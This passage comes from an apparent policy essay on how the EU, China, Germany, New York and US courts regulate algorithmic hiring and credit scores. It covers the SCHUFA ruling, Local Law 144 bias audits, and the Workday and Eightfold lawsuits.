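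If a vendor puts a hiring score on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining on new data counts as a change in design. If it doesn't, a vendor could retrain an old model on the results of the model's own decisions for years without the rule on feedback loops ever applying.

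The amendments now allow employers and lenders that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The text mentions cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations" as a particular reason, but states that nobody has to carry out such checks.

### Social scoring and China

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned some scores outright. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is either out of proportion to the behaviour or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. An ordinary credit score used for lending meets neither condition, so the ban doesn't cover it. An employer that rejects applicants because of an AI credit score might violate the ban, depending largely on whether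 a regulator thinks debt is unrelated to the job.

China has no national score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour, though people often explain the ban by pointing to one. In 2014 its State Council published a plan to make companies, officials, courts and individuals more trustworthy by recording and sharing their breaches of the rules, and many separate schemes followed. Courts publish a list of people who could obey a judgment but don't, and those people can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Regulators keep blacklists of companies, and the central bank runs a fairly ordinary credit registry. A few cities, including Rongcheng in Shandong province, tried schemes in which residents started with 1,000 points. *China's Social Credit System* (Creemers, 2018) calls the result "an ecosystem of initiatives". Much of it consists of lists and shared databases that don't use AI.

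Like the practices the European ban targets, the Chinese schemes do involve reuse, since one authority's blacklist can lead many others to impose penalties. Reuse is also how the Swedish default flag left people without jobs. The ban could stop a second use of this kind, but it doesn't require anyone to measure the effects of the first.

### SCHUFA and the right to an explanation

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan, and that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

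The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the bureau would not have to. The same reasoning could apply to hiring software in Europe. A vendor could not avoid responsibility by arguing that a recruiter made the final decision if the recruiter nearly always follows the score.

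People affected by such a decision can generally request human review and contest the result. These rights are individual, so a thousand borrowers could each have their scores corrected without anyone learning whether low scores cause default.

People can still use their individual rights to gather evidence about a population if they pool the records they obtain. In 2018 two German campaign groups ran OpenSCHUFA, which asked people to request their credit records and donate them for analysis. The donors were volunteers who probably had more complaints than most people, so their records could reveal odd cases but not how common those cases were. A project could track change, which a single collection can't show, by asking the same people for their records every year.

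### New York's audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some kinds of hiring software to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates in advance that the software will be used. The auditor compares how often candidates are selected, or how often they score above the median, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The required comparisons don't include age or disability, and an employer may keep using the software whatever the audit finds.

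The law requires the published summary to include one figure that bears on the whole population, the number of applicants in each group. Anyone who kept two years' summaries could see if one group had stopped applying. But the law doesn't require a comparison between years, and an employer can take a summary down six months after it stops using the software.

The rules also allow several employers to share one audit based on their pooled data. Pooling hid the disparities in pymetrics' records until Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately.

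Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer can decide that its software doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders can't check that decision.

The city's own checks were weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department has since started its own investigations and issued its first fines, but names no employer that paid one. Better enforcement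 would produce more audits, but they would still test selection rates, which a drifting score can pass.

### Workday and the missing ages

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of whether a vendor is liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). The claims rely partly on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. In March 2026 the judge allowed disparate impact claims to go ahead (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). In June she also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from California (Maatman, Brown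 and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). If that reasoning holds, one state's law could apply to jobs across the country.

More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group so that each person would have to sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and argues that for most of the group there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The judge will hear the motion on 9 March 2027.

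Workday may be right on each of these points, which together show how little anyone had to record. Applicants can't tell whether a model scored them, and nobody can use the data to check how the software treated older applicants.

One of Workday's arguments is that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comes close to a proper test because it compares scored with unscored applicants. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and these accounts come from people who were suing. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through at both groups of employers, before and after each employer in the first group turned the feature on.

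### Whether an applicant's score is a consumer report

Kistler and Bhaumik's case against Eightfold relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them for lenders, landlords or employers. The case doesn't depend on discrimination. Fortune (2026) compares the claim to the rule that a credit bureau must tell people what lowered their score. According to Akin Gump, the complaint alleges that Eightfold gives applicants labels such as "team player" or "introvert". If Eightfold's assessments are consumer reports, applicants could see these labels and dispute them.

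Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argued that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it sells software that employers build into their own systems, and the software analyses information that applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also gathers data from other sources, such as social media profiles. Whether it is a consumer reporting agency may therefore depend on where the data come from. Mills still described the question as open in October.

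In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on scores for workers that took a view close to the plaintiffs', but it withdrew the guidance in 2025. If the plaintiffs won, applicants would get notice of their scores and a way to correct errors. Eightfold would still not have to study how its scores affect applicants in general, because the Act's duty of accuracy concerns the person in the report.

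### The federal retreat and the states

Disparate impact is also the one part of American employment law that regularly makes employers compare a score with the goal behind it. An employer whose test disproportionately excludes a protected group must show that the test is related to the job. Federal guidelines from 1978, which also contain the four-fifths rule, set out how to do this, usually with a study of whether people who score well also work well. Under the guidelines, such a study can become outdated, and changes in the labour market are one factor in deciding whether it has. Widespread learning by applicants to write for the model would seem to be such a change.

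This obligation starts only once a disparity appears. If all groups pass at equal rates, the doctrine never requires a score to identify people who can do the job. The federal government has also been withdrawing from the doctrine. In April 2025, an executive order made such cases a low priority for agencies. According to Mills, the Justice Department argued in a memo of 9 June 2026 that the guidelines on disparate impact conflict with the civil rights statute they interpret, and 14 state attorneys general replied in September that the doctrine remains lawful. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and a memo can't repeal a statute. But to bring a lawsuit, they usually need to know that a model scored them.

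The government may also stop collecting some of the evidence. Large employers must report the sex and race of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission every year. The commission has proposed ending this requirement, and the public response has been mixed, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. The reports are an imprecise measure because they cover employees and not applicants, but they are among the few records that would show a slow change across thousands of employers.

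Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has discriminatory effects in employment, whatever the employer intended. Since October, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). California's rule may prove more useful for studying drift. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which is long enough to compare several groups of applicants if someone gets permission to examine the data.

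### What lawmakers could add

New York shows how adding audits, the obvious remedy, can fail. The employer picks the auditor, a clean report is good publicity, and the law names what is easiest to measure. An audit for show may be worse than none, since it lets an employer tell a rejected applicant that experts have checked the software. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having the regulator assign auditors and by requiring results for each position, with several years side by side. These audits still would not test whether the right people get through.

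A monitoring duty could require the scorer to report the average score, the proxy and an independent measure of the stated goal each year. The main objection is cost. Suppose an employer gives 200 applicants a work-sample test each year, pays each applicant $50 and spends $25 marking each test. The total would be $15,000 a year, which is $5 per hire for a company that hires 3,000 people a year but $1,500 per hire for one that hires ten. It would make more sense to put the duty on the vendor, which could run one programme for all its small customers.

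A vendor might also look for a work sample that its favourite candidates happened to do well on, so the regulator should probably choose the measure, or at least keep the vendor from marking it.

Giving researchers access takes less work from the scorer, because the researchers do the analysis. The EU already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. This covers LinkedIn, but not vendors like Workday or bureaus like SCHUFA. In the United States, vendors have a stronger reason to refuse access than privacy or trade secrets, because any disparity a researcher finds is also evidence for a lawsuit. Pymetrics took that risk when its competitors didn't have to, and compulsory access would at least treat them alike. Lawmakers could instead promise vendors immunity for what researchers find, but then the people harmed couldn't recover damages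 for it.

Limits on reusing data are easy to write into law. For example, a rule that credit data may be used only for lending would keep it out of hiring and insurance. One objection is that scorers lose information and may replace it with something worse. This could explain why one study of American bans on employers' credit checks found that the bans harmed black workers. Models can also often infer the restricted information from other data, so a limit on data may do little without a check on results.

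The law already sets expiry dates for some facts. American credit bureaus must drop most negative entries after seven years. On the day of its main SCHUFA ruling, the EU court also decided that credit bureaus can't keep a record of someone's release from debts for longer than the public insolvency register does. In Germany that was six months, and SCHUFA had kept such records for three years. If a deleted fact is still predictive, as old bankruptcies were for credit cards, lenders charge other borrowers for the extra risk. The benefit to the person whose record is deleted also varies, as the Swedish and American studies of employment found.

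Nobody has to retire a scoring model in the same way. A law could make a model's approval lapse after, say, three years, but the vendor would have a strong incentive to retrain the model on decisions it had shaped and present the result as new. A lapse would help only if renewal required evidence from people the old model had not selected, which the vendor would have to collect from the start.
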